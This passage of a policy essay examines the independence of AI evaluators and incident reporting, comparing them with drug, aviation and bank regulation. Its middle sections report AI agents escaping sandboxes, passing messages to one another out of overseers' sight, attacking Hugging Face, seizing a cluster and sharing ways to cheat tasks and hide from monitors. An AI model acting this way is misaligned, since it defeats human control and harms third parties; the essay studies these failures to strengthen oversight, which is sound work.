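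This record is good evidence that METR doesn't do Anthropic favours. It is weaker evidence against a shared outlook, because both times METR agreed with Anthropic on the most important conclusion, that the risk of catastrophe was low. They may well be right. Competent people from outside this community could check if they had the same evidence, but Anthropic's redactions prevent that. Gyges goes too far in concluding from the ties alone that METR can't be a meaningful check, since a conflict serious enough for recusal doesn't prove that a finding is biased, but METR shouldn't be the only organisation that sees the evidence.

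### Evaluators who worry about the same things

A shared outlook doesn't have to make evaluators lenient. METR's stated purpose is to learn whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems, and people who fear that outcome may be harder on a developer than the average citizen would be. They may also pay less attention to other harms, such as fraud, discrimination or bad medical advice. Curi reports that critics have singled out some evaluators both for closeness to the companies and for ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has directed much of its money towards AI risk.

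Kalkar and colleagues warn of "industry and ideological capture" and note that the laws and bills on independent verification focus on catastrophic risks at frontier companies. They propose leaving the verification criteria to lawmakers. This would stop a small profession from setting the public's priorities, though lawmakers would still need expert advice about dangers they hadn't thought of.

The AI evaluation profession is small. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) examined the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum and found the same people at several of them. A METR board member who was formerly METR's chief operating officer had been a founding adviser to Transluce. The chief executive of Guidelight, another forum member, had been OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Bak-Coleman adds that many of the organisations grew with funding from effective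 altruism, with exceptions such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

Donations can connect evaluators to developers too. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted gifts. Transluce gives donors no editorial control. But if those employees' wealth is largely in their companies' shares, a fall in a developer's value would shrink an important source of Transluce's income.

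Overlap between evaluators reduces the value of a second opinion. Suppose each of three evaluators has a 20% chance of missing a danger. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they instead reach the same verdict in half of all cases because they reason alike, and their mistakes are independent in the other half, the chance that all three miss it rises to 10.4%. That is thirteen times as high, although each evaluator's own miss rate is still 20%. The AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to embed several organisations and to incorporate differing viewpoints. Hiring three organisations from the same circle would meet the first request but largely defeat the purpose of the second.

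### Why public institutes struggle to hire

Government testers could widen the range of outlooks, but they have to compete for the same people. Ordinary US civil service salaries are capped a little below $200,000. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute advertised technical salaries of up to about £145,000. Anthropic's advertised salaries for research scientists that year often started above $300,000, not counting shares. An older recruitment page from METR describes its pay as competitive with technology jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area, "excluding equity". For early employees of a successful developer, equity can be worth far more than salary.

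Low pay can make capture more likely in two ways. First, it can leave regulators understaffed, and Von Knebel observes that understaffed regulators rely more on the industry for information and even for staff. Second, a large pay gap makes a future industry job more valuable, which increases the temptation to be lenient. Lucca and colleagues found that more bank regulators left for the private sector during booms and that the better educated left sooner. If the same happens in AI, public institutes will lose their best people when developers are growing fastest and need the most scrutiny.

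### What could reduce the bias

**Cooling-off periods.** A senior US bank examiner can't take pay from a bank for a year after leaving the job of supervising it. Rules like this target the favours that Cornaggia and colleagues found. Von Knebel warns that they also deter good applicants, who may not accept a public job that limits their next one. Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao found US federal salaries bunched just below the level at which stricter limits on later jobs apply, which suggests that some officials give up pay to avoid those limits.

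A temporary ban on evaluators joining any AI developer would rule out most of the jobs they are qualified for. A ban covering only the companies an evaluator has recently examined would hurt recruitment less and would address the bias that both Kempf and Cornaggia et al. measured. It would not remove the wider leniency towards possible employers that Tabakovic and Wollmann observed. The evaluator's employer or a public fund could pay a salary during the waiting period.

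An even less burdensome rule would require evaluators to report their first serious contact with a developer about a job and immediately stop working on its assessment. Since 2010, US law has required credit rating agencies to check for conflicts of interest when an analyst leaves for a company whose rating they worked on in the previous year, and to revise the rating if a conflict influenced it and a change is needed. AI evaluation organizations could add a similar review by having a colleague repeat the departing person's analysis, provided the contract with the developer keeps the evidence available.

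**Bans on holding equity.** Anthropic already opposes its evaluators holding equity, and Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it. Compliance with such rules is easy to check, and they cost the public nothing. They are most useful for evaluators who used to work for a developer, since they may have left with shares worth more than years of an evaluator's salary.

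A ban on evaluators owning shares in the developers they evaluate needs to cover those developers' rivals too, because an evaluator who owns shares in one developer could profit from a harsh report on another. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar the arrangement on that ground alone. American heart specialists follow a stricter rule when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing product may discuss the affected recommendations but may not vote on them. Equity rules do not affect friendships or a shared outlook between evaluators and developers.

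Rotating inspectors and auditors interrupts the relationships Kwak described before they become too comfortable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants and normally limits each to seven years at one site. The lead partner on a US public company's audit must change every five years. But newcomers know less. Marshall Geiger and K. Raghunandan found in 2002 that auditors were more likely to miss signs of an approaching bankruptcy in their early years with a client.

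For most embedded AI evaluators, unfamiliarity with the company is currently a bigger problem than overfamiliarity. Transluce's assessment at OpenAI lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months, too short for anyone to settle in. Rotation will matter more for open-ended placements such as METR's at Anthropic, where replacing one or two of the six staff at a time would preserve most of the team's knowledge. Moving the same people between Anthropic and OpenAI would do little to change a shared outlook, so some replacements should come from other fields, such as aviation safety, fraud investigation or medicine.

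Publicly funded training is the slowest remedy here, but the only one that enlarges the pool of evaluators. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, along with independent sources of funding. In cybersecurity, the United States already offers CyberCorps scholarships, which pay for a degree in return for a period of government work. A similar scheme for AI evaluation could recruit people who have never worked at an AI laboratory or relied on one for a grant.

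Trainees would still need to practise on frontier models, which the developers control. Many would leave for the laboratories once their service ended unless public pay improved. Congress lets federal bank regulators set salaries outside the ordinary civil service scale, and it could let agencies that test AI do the same.

Building a larger pool of evaluators would take years, but better records of each evaluation could let more outsiders check the work sooner. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed repeatable tests and expertise alongside access. Repeatable tests allow sceptics from outside the evaluators' social circle, with different assumptions, to check the results.

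## Who collects the warning signs

Sceptics can repeat a test only after somebody has noticed a danger worth testing for. An evaluator that correctly judges 95% of the warning signs it receives, but receives only 30% of them, would catch 28.5% of the problems. A weaker evaluator that judges 70% correctly but receives 90% of the signs would catch 63%. A company that controls the collection of warning signs can therefore weaken oversight without pressuring the evaluator.

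The body that approved a product is a poor choice to monitor it for harm afterwards. Evidence of harm suggests that the approval was a mistake, so the people who gave it have a reason not to search hard and to interpret ambiguous evidence in the product's favor. Economists have made a formal case for separate monitors before and after approval, but the history of a painkiller shows the conflict most clearly.

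### Vioxx and the office that could only advise

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. The drug was supposed to be gentler on the stomach than older painkillers, and a Merck trial of about 8,000 patients confirmed this in 2000. The same trial found several times as many heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, one of the older drugs. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The FDA had to negotiate the wording of a warning with the company, and the new label appeared only in April 2002. About 20 million Americans had taken Vioxx by the time Merck withdrew it in September 2004, after a trial against a placebo found roughly twice the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

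Two offices in the FDA's drug centre shared responsibility for Vioxx. The Office of New Drugs had approved it and was also responsible for deciding what to do about any later problem. The Office of Drug Safety studied harm from drugs after they went on sale, but could only advise.

David Graham, a senior scientist in the FDA's safety office, led a study of the records of 1.4 million members of Kaiser Permanente, a health organisation. Patients on high doses of Vioxx had about three and a half times the risk of serious heart disease of patients on Celebrex, a competing drug. In November 2004 he told the Senate Finance Committee that managers had pressed him to soften his conclusions before a conference. By his account, the head of the Office of New Drugs suggested changing them because the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning against high doses. The decision about a warning should instead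 depend on the findings.

Graham also testified that a division regards a drug it has approved as "its own child". He estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, though he had earlier estimated about 28,000. FDA managers disputed his figures and his account of the pressure. Whatever the true total, the arrangement was flawed because the office with the most reason to doubt his evidence also had the power to disregard it.

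This may not have been capture in the strict sense, because an agency that protects its own reputation can help a drug maker without any pressure from the company. But critics also blamed the fees and deadlines that tied the FDA's reviewers to industry.

In *The Future of Drug Safety* (2006), the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, recommended giving the two offices joint authority over safety decisions after approval and placing safety staff on the teams that review new drugs. It did not recommend a separate agency. Senators Charles Grassley and Christopher Dodd had wanted to go further and create an independent centre within the FDA for the safety of marketed drugs. Congress created neither the centre nor a separate agency, and in May 2007 the Senate rejected Grassley's amendment on joint authority by 47 votes to 46.

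The law that Congress did pass in 2007 let the FDA order a label change or a new safety study, where previously it had to persuade the company. But the Office of New Drugs kept the final say, and it and the safety office still answered to the same director. The FDA later promised the safety staff a stronger voice in an internal agreement that its managers could rewrite.

The 2007 law also required the FDA to build a monitoring system, which became Sentinel. Until then the agency had relied mainly on reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers. Such reports work well for detecting rare and strange reactions but badly for detecting an increase in a common disease. Suppose 5 in 1,000 people of a certain age have a heart attack each year, and a drug raises the figure to 7.5. A doctor with 100 patients on the drug would expect 0.75 heart attacks a year instead of 0.5 and notice nothing. A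 database of a million such patients would show 7,500 heart attacks a year instead of 5,000.

Sentinel can make that comparison because insurers and health systems run the FDA's queries on their own records and return summary results. The results can also ease concerns about a drug. After the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, it received many reports of serious bleeding. Sentinel's pilot version found no higher rate of bleeding among new users of dabigatran than among new users of warfarin, an older drug, though the comparison did not fully adjust for differences between the patients. The FDA no longer depends on the manufacturer to notice a pattern, though FDA staff still choose which patterns to look for.

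### An investigator outside the regulator

The United States has separate agencies for investigating aviation accidents and regulating aviation. Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 to find the causes of transport accidents, and at first attached it to the Department of Transportation. The department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose decisions the board might have to criticise.

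In 1972 a DC-10 airliner lost a cargo door over Ontario and landed safely. The NTSB recommended changes to the door, but the FAA left them to a voluntary arrangement with the manufacturer. In March 1974 another DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. Later that year Congress passed an act that removed the NTSB from the Department of Transportation, reasoning that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" from every other agency.

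The NTSB can demand evidence and publish its conclusions, including those about the FAA. In 2025 it found that the FAA's ineffective oversight contributed to a Boeing 737 MAX 9 losing a panel in flight the year before. It can't ground an aircraft, and the FAA may reject its recommendations. Manufacturers take part in its investigations because they know the aircraft best, but the board sets the scope and writes the report. The board's independence from the president is also limited, since President Trump removed its vice chair in May 2025.

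Accident investigators usually arrive after people have died, so aviation also collects reports of near misses. In December 1974, a TWA flight descended too early towards Washington and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. The FAA then set up a national reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so NASA has run it since 1976. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. AI has no equivalent of the NTSB or this scheme.

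### How OpenAI missed its own warning signs

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of how its agents escaped. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without general internet access, but could install software through a shared service called Artifactory. They used Artifactory first as a message board and then as a route to the internet. The June alert in the following timeline comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

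| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Left messages for one another, then reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw examples of both in late May |
| 27 June | Used the message board to move through the network | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it and let the evaluation continue |
| 4 to 8 July | Overloaded Artifactory, then built a new board after the repair | Security staff rebuilt Artifactory, and evaluations resumed |
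| 10 to 13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19 to 21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI responded to an alert, connected the two attacks and disclosed its role |

OpenAI had much of the information it needed, but it was spread among different people. The leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. They fixed what looked like an ordinary security fault, and testing resumed.

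OpenAI had also built monitors that read a model's chain of thought, but did not run them on these evaluations. It later calculated that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The company's estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI had improved the monitors by studying this incident. Still, OpenAI was already using such monitors elsewhere, so a lack of technology doesn't explain the failure.

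OpenAI needed outside help to make even the final connection. According to the timeline in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to ask for help revoking stolen credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

OpenAI has since changed the default. When a severe alert arrives, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, staff needed a reason to stop. The new rule should shorten delays, but OpenAI's own staff still operate the monitors and decide what counts as severe.

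### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, instead of the two initially planned, and received more than 1,000 transcripts. METR used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

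OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the signs from May and the later compromise of its own cluster. The June alert fell within that period, but the terms excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. Mission Local reported that the investigators agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew. Outsiders therefore learned very little about the failure to detect the warning signs, though they learned a great deal about the agents.

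METR's staff wrote that they worried a harsh process might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected their judgment calls over drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. An NTSB investigator doesn't have this worry, because an airline can't decline the next investigation. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes with deep access, which it accepts could take weeks or months.

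### Incidents that came out later

The July disclosure was incomplete. In late August, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale and the AI researcher Cormac Slade Byrd searched the internet for traces of stray agents. They found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers. The agents had used it as another message board, where they shared ways to cheat on tasks and hide from monitors.

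In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks. Four people told them that attempts to widen the internal inquiry had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged investigation. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, the company confirmed the incident only after the Reuters report and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour. Two members of Congress had already asked OpenAI about similar cases, and one said the company had refused to answer.

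On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary policy, together with six incident reports. California's attorney general sued the company two months later. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every case. OpenAI had made only 27 of these cases public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

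The state has not proved its allegations. The undisclosed cases may be trivial, but outsiders cannot check without descriptions of them. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it had been open and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. The complaint has some merit, because if the company that discloses most attracts the most lawsuits, its competitors have a reason to search less. Aviation's waiver for honest reports addresses this problem, though it does not cover deliberate violations.

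After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from another organisation's test environment and entered the live systems of real organisations without permission. That is about one transcript in 35,000, so reading a small sample would almost certainly have missed them all. Anthropic deserves credit for searching and for publishing the results, but it chose the records and the search method, and the later discovery of the fourth incident shows that the first search was incomplete.

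Commercial interest isn't the only reason for missed warning signs. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that sells no models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions against real systems and people in ten of its own test runs.

### Who must report an incident

Three laws require developers to report incidents, but all of them concentrate on serious harm.

| Law | Recipient | Main triggers | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
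|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Death or injury from a loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat to life | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state, with a new oversight office in its financial regulator | Largely the same as California's | 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
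| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities | Death, serious harm to health, property or rights, or disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Duty in force since August 2025; Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |

A California official told legislators that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured. The law does cover a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, even if nobody is hurt, unless this happens during an evaluation designed to provoke that behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out that this exempts the kind of testing in which OpenAI's models escaped. The exemption makes sense while a model is inside a sealed test, since tests are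 meant to find misbehaviour, but not once it has entered another company's servers.

Another SB 53 requirement could give the state earlier warnings. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But the developer performs the assessment and writes the summary. At the hearing in August, the chair of the responsible Assembly committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53.

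In Europe, the difficulty is which models the reporting duty covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* observed that the duty begins when a company places a model on the market, but an internal research model carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so the Commission has a stronger claim to a report about that model. The Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the German wiki but would not say when. European reports go to officials, not the public, so researchers had to discover the wiki themselves.

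*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of the EU and 19 countries that host no frontier developer. Almost all the evaluation bodies it found lacked the power to act on their findings. Only 22% of the provisions it catalogued were in binding law, and incident reports mostly went through channels built for other purposes. Reports in such channels usually start with the business that uses an AI system, and that business may not know about an escape during training. The sample excludes the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models, so it describes the governments with the least direct access to the evidence.

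Gomez and colleagues, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, compared SB 53 with the EU Act and found the same gaps in both. Neither law requires developers to report near misses or provides a way to combine related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold. Eighty harmless escapes would therefore go unreported, even though together they would show that a company's containment doesn't work. Requiring developers to report every anomaly, however, would overwhelm officials with trivial cases. Aviation collects reports of small events separately, without penalties, and has specialists look for patterns in them.

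### Warnings from employees and outside researchers

Graham could take his evidence to the Senate, and insiders helped Reuters establish what OpenAI knew about the wiki. Employees are valuable because they see evidence that no reporting rule anticipated. They can also be wrong or lack context, so an evaluator needs to be able to check their warnings.

SB 53 protects some people who report warning signs. A developer may not retaliate against an employee who warns the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The strongest protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They may not cover an engineer on another team who stumbles on a message board, or embedded evaluators, who work for someone else. The law also doesn't protect leaks to newspapers, which is how the public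 learned that OpenAI had kept the wiki incident quiet.

SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. OpenAI has a policy inviting staff to escalate safety concerns that discussion hasn't resolved. An internal complaint can reach someone able to stop a test within minutes. But the company decides what happens to the complaint, and in May the warning inside OpenAI didn't reach the right people. In Europe, employees can use a confidential tool that the AI Office opened in November 2025. In 2025, Grassley, who chaired the hearing where Graham testified, introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

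Outside researchers can look for warning signs without the developer's permission, but they see only what is publicly visible. Nightingale could find the wiki because the agents wrote on a public page, often under names such as "OpenAIResearcher". Fortune (2026) reported that researchers then identified more affected sites within days. The same method would not detect agents that tampered with a company's private network.

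Two independent searches also help estimate how many incidents both have missed. Suppose a developer finds 40 incidents and outsiders find 20, of which 10 are already on the developer's list. This overlap suggests that the developer catches about half of all incidents, so the true total is about 80, and 30 remain undiscovered. Biologists use this method to count fish. It underestimates the total if some incidents are easy for everyone to find and others are hard, as is likely here. It also requires the developer's complete list, with enough detail to match the cases. California alleges that OpenAI refused to provide such a list.

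## Who must act on a finding

A complete list of incidents would protect people only if those who received it had to act. Regulators have sometimes known about serious problems for years and done little, and in some cases industry influence contributed to this. Companies can influence a regulator's response by negotiating its budget and timetable, or by threatening to move to a competing regulator. Some regulators also hesitate to use the strong powers they have.

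### How drug makers came to fund their regulator

In 1992 the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). That year Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), which let the agency charge drug makers fees to pay for more reviewers. In return the FDA accepted deadlines. It aims to decide 90% of ordinary applications within 10 months and 90% of priority applications within six.

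For drugs with a new active ingredient, the review period now starts after a two-month check of the application, so the goals amount to 12 and 8 months. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce puts the median approval times at exactly 12 and 8 months. It also credits the fees with raising the share of new medicines approved first in the United States from 30% to about 70%.

Fees paid for 77% of the FDA's spending on drug review in fiscal year 2025, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. The law sets a minimum for the taxpayers' share, which was $288 million that year, while the FDA spent $1.36 billion in fees. Across the whole agency, which also regulates food and tobacco, fees make up about 52% of the 2026 budget, based on figures in the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026).

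No single drug maker can use the fees it pays to punish the FDA, because the agency pools the money and a company owes the application fee when it applies, whether or not the agency approves the drug.

The industry as a whole has more leverage, because the law authorizing the FDA's fees expires every five years and the agency negotiates the terms of each renewal with industry representatives. If Congress let the law lapse, the FDA could no longer collect the fees, as the biotechnology trade group BIO (2026) points out. At the end of fiscal 2025, the agency's reserve would have covered about 11.5 weeks of fee-funded work.

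These negotiations influence which of the FDA's functions get money. Until 2002, the agency could not spend company fees on monitoring drugs already on sale. Vioxx was launched during this period. The fees paid for faster approvals, while taxpayers had to fund the search for harm afterwards. Later renewals allowed spending on safety, and the fees now help fund Sentinel.

The current law expires on 30 September 2027. The law firm Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after more than a year of talks, the FDA released the terms it had agreed with industry, and that it must send its final recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027. The terms would cut the programme's base revenue by a net $48 million. Eglovitch's *PDUFA VIII* (2026) reports that industry representatives questioned during the talks why the FDA's fee-funded payroll had grown in a year of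 staff cuts. In November an FDA official said the midterm elections were unlikely to affect the renewal.

Industry also appears to have won a concession. The FDA had sought a $10 million penalty for companies that first test a drug on humans abroad, but the two sides moved to a fee cut of about $2 million for companies that run those first tests in the United States, according to BioCentury (2026). The dispute was about where companies do research, so it is weak evidence about safety, but it shows that the companies paying the fees can bargain with the agency over policy.

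### Approvals just before a deadline

A missed deadline embarrasses the FDA immediately, while a hasty approval may cause no visible trouble for years. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs the FDA approved shortly before its deadlines with drugs it approved at other times, to test whether this difference affected its decisions.

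The FDA found errors in the researchers' data, and the researchers published corrected figures. Fierce Healthcare reported that of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. These percentages correspond to about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few misclassified cases could change the result considerably.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up study covering a longer period, found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines and that these approvals more often led to withdrawals, severe warnings or safety alerts. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggest that these problems may have arisen because reviewers short of time cut back the final discussions, in which they settle the wording of a label and the plan for managing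 a drug's risks.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed this result in *Time Enough for Safety*. They reported clear errors in the data and said the analysis had left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting for both, they found that the link between time pressure and later safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". All three worked for the FDA, which had an interest in the answer, but their objection is reasonable. Reviewers may take longest over drugs with awkward evidence, and these drugs could cause more safety problems later even without a deadline.

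There is therefore much better evidence that deadlines change when the FDA decides than that they make its decisions worse. Even if deadlines caused the whole difference in the corrected 2008 figures, they would account for about nine additional drugs with severe problems in 13 years. In return, patients got hundreds of drugs sooner. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines could be beneficial overall.

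An AI regulator with a statutory review period would face the same pressure. A developer losing sales every week will complain about delay long before anyone can show that a hurried approval was a mistake.

### Washington Mutual and a regulator that needed its fees

American banks, unlike drug makers, have been able to choose their regulator. A bank's regulator depends on its charter, or operating licence, which the bank can apply to change. Before 2011, a bank could become a thrift, a savings institution that specialises in mortgages, supervised by the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). The OTS was funded by fees from the thrifts it supervised, so it lost income whenever one left. In March 2007 Countrywide, one of the country's largest mortgage lenders, moved its bank from another federal regulator to the OTS.

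Washington Mutual was the largest thrift and supplied 12% to 15% of the Office of Thrift Supervision's (OTS) revenue between 2003 and 2008. Its sales of securities backed by subprime mortgages rose from $2.5 billion in 2000 to $29 billion in 2006. OTS examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank in five years, so sensing and evaluation were working reasonably well. But according to a Senate staff report described in InvestmentNews' *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu*, the OTS relied on the bank to correct its problems voluntarily and never forced a change when the bank failed to correct them.

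The OTS also blocked the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) from conducting its own examinations of Washington Mutual. The FDIC had a strong reason to press for firmer action, because it insured the bank's deposits and would have had to cover losses. An agreement between the agencies limited when the FDIC could step in, and government inspectors concluded that it kept the FDIC from getting the information it needed, as American Banker's *Wamu Policing Slammed; Levin Blames OTS Execs* reported. The OTS's director, John Reich, had called Washington Mutual "my largest constituent".

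Washington Mutual failed in September 2008 with $307 billion in assets, the largest bank failure in American history. The OTS's weakness probably had causes besides fees, since its leaders generally believed in light regulation. Banks under stricter agencies also came close to collapse.

Evidence from banking supports the concern about letting firms choose their regulator. Marcelo Rezende, an economist at the Federal Reserve, found in 2014 that banks got better supervisory ratings after switching regulators, and then failed more often than other banks with the same ratings. In the same year, Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found that when federal and state examiners took turns inspecting the same banks, federal examiners lowered ratings about twice as often. They attributed the gap mainly to the states' concern for their local economies and found no sign that the revolving door explained it.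 A bank can therefore gain from choosing a lenient regulator even if nobody at that regulator has acted improperly.

Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2010 and made it harder for a bank under an enforcement order to change its charter. Banks can still choose between a national and a state charter.

AI developers can choose among jurisdictions in a similar way. A company can offer the same model in every market but give European customers the full documentation that EU law requires and disclose less elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues cite this argument and the objection that the EU's code of practice covers the model itself, which is expensive to customise for each market. If the objection is right, the strictest large market would set the standard for everyone. A developer could still avoid that standard by releasing its model elsewhere first or by keeping the model for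 internal use.

### Credit Suisse and the powers its supervisor held back

The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, had no domestic competitor in supervising Credit Suisse, and it had plenty of information about the bank. In its December 2023 review of the bank's collapse, FINMA counted 108 on-site inspections between 2018 and 2022. These identified 382 points on which the bank had to act, 113 of which FINMA had rated as high or critical risk. Credit Suisse still had repeated scandals throughout those years. In March 2023, as customers withdrew their money, the government arranged the bank's sale to its rival UBS.

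FINMA argued that it had reached the limits of its powers. It couldn't fine a bank, and it rarely published its enforcement cases. But Swiss law let it demand more capital, confiscate profits from serious violations, ban executives from the industry and, as a last resort, withdraw a bank's licence. FINMA opened enforcement cases against Credit Suisse, but it mostly ordered improvements and waited for the bank to make them.

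In 2017 FINMA used its discretion in Credit Suisse's favour, granting it relief from a change in how the parent bank had to value its subsidiaries. The relief made the parent look better capitalised than it otherwise would have. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry criticised this decision in December 2024, though it blamed the bank's managers for the collapse.

This record proves that FINMA responded weakly, but not that it was captured, since a cautious regulator may have reached the same decisions without any pressure. FINMA's strongest powers were also dangerous to use, because publicly removing a fragile bank's leaders or threatening its licence could have started the run on deposits that FINMA wanted to prevent. A regulator that can choose only between sending a private letter and taking a step that could cause a bank run will usually send the letter. Fines and temporary restrictions are intermediate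 options, and in 2025 the Swiss government proposed letting FINMA impose fines.

The same problem will grow in AI as more hospitals, banks and public agencies depend on a few models. An official might hesitate to withdraw a model that millions of people use at work, even on good evidence, but could more easily restrict one dangerous capability or stop new customers from signing up.

### What public AI bodies can do

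The main public bodies that examine frontier models have very different powers:

| Body | How it gets access | What it can do after a bad finding |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Agreements with developers | Advise the government and publish |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Voluntary agreements with developers | Advise the government and issue voluntary guidelines |
| EU AI Office | Legal power to demand information and access | Require safeguards; restrict, withdraw or recall a model; seek fines |

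**United Kingdom.** The institute's founding document, published in November 2023, states that it "is not a regulator" and "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions". It adds that the institute's evaluations are not meant to designate any system as safe. The essay *Powerless Intelligence* quotes these passages and interprets them as the government deliberately giving up enforcement in exchange for access to models and peace with existing regulators.

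That trade made sense in 2023, when no British law required developers to give the institute access. It also let the institute build up technical staff before Parliament had agreed on any rules. If the law guaranteed access, the institute would not need the trade, and a developer could not respond to a harsh finding by withholding its next model.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) notes that CAISI calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, and argues that model reviews without consequences are not meaningful oversight. This is a fair criticism of CAISI as a regulator, but its work can still inform officials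 elsewhere who have the power to act.

**European Union.** Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Through its AI Office, the Commission can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to test it, and order a provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

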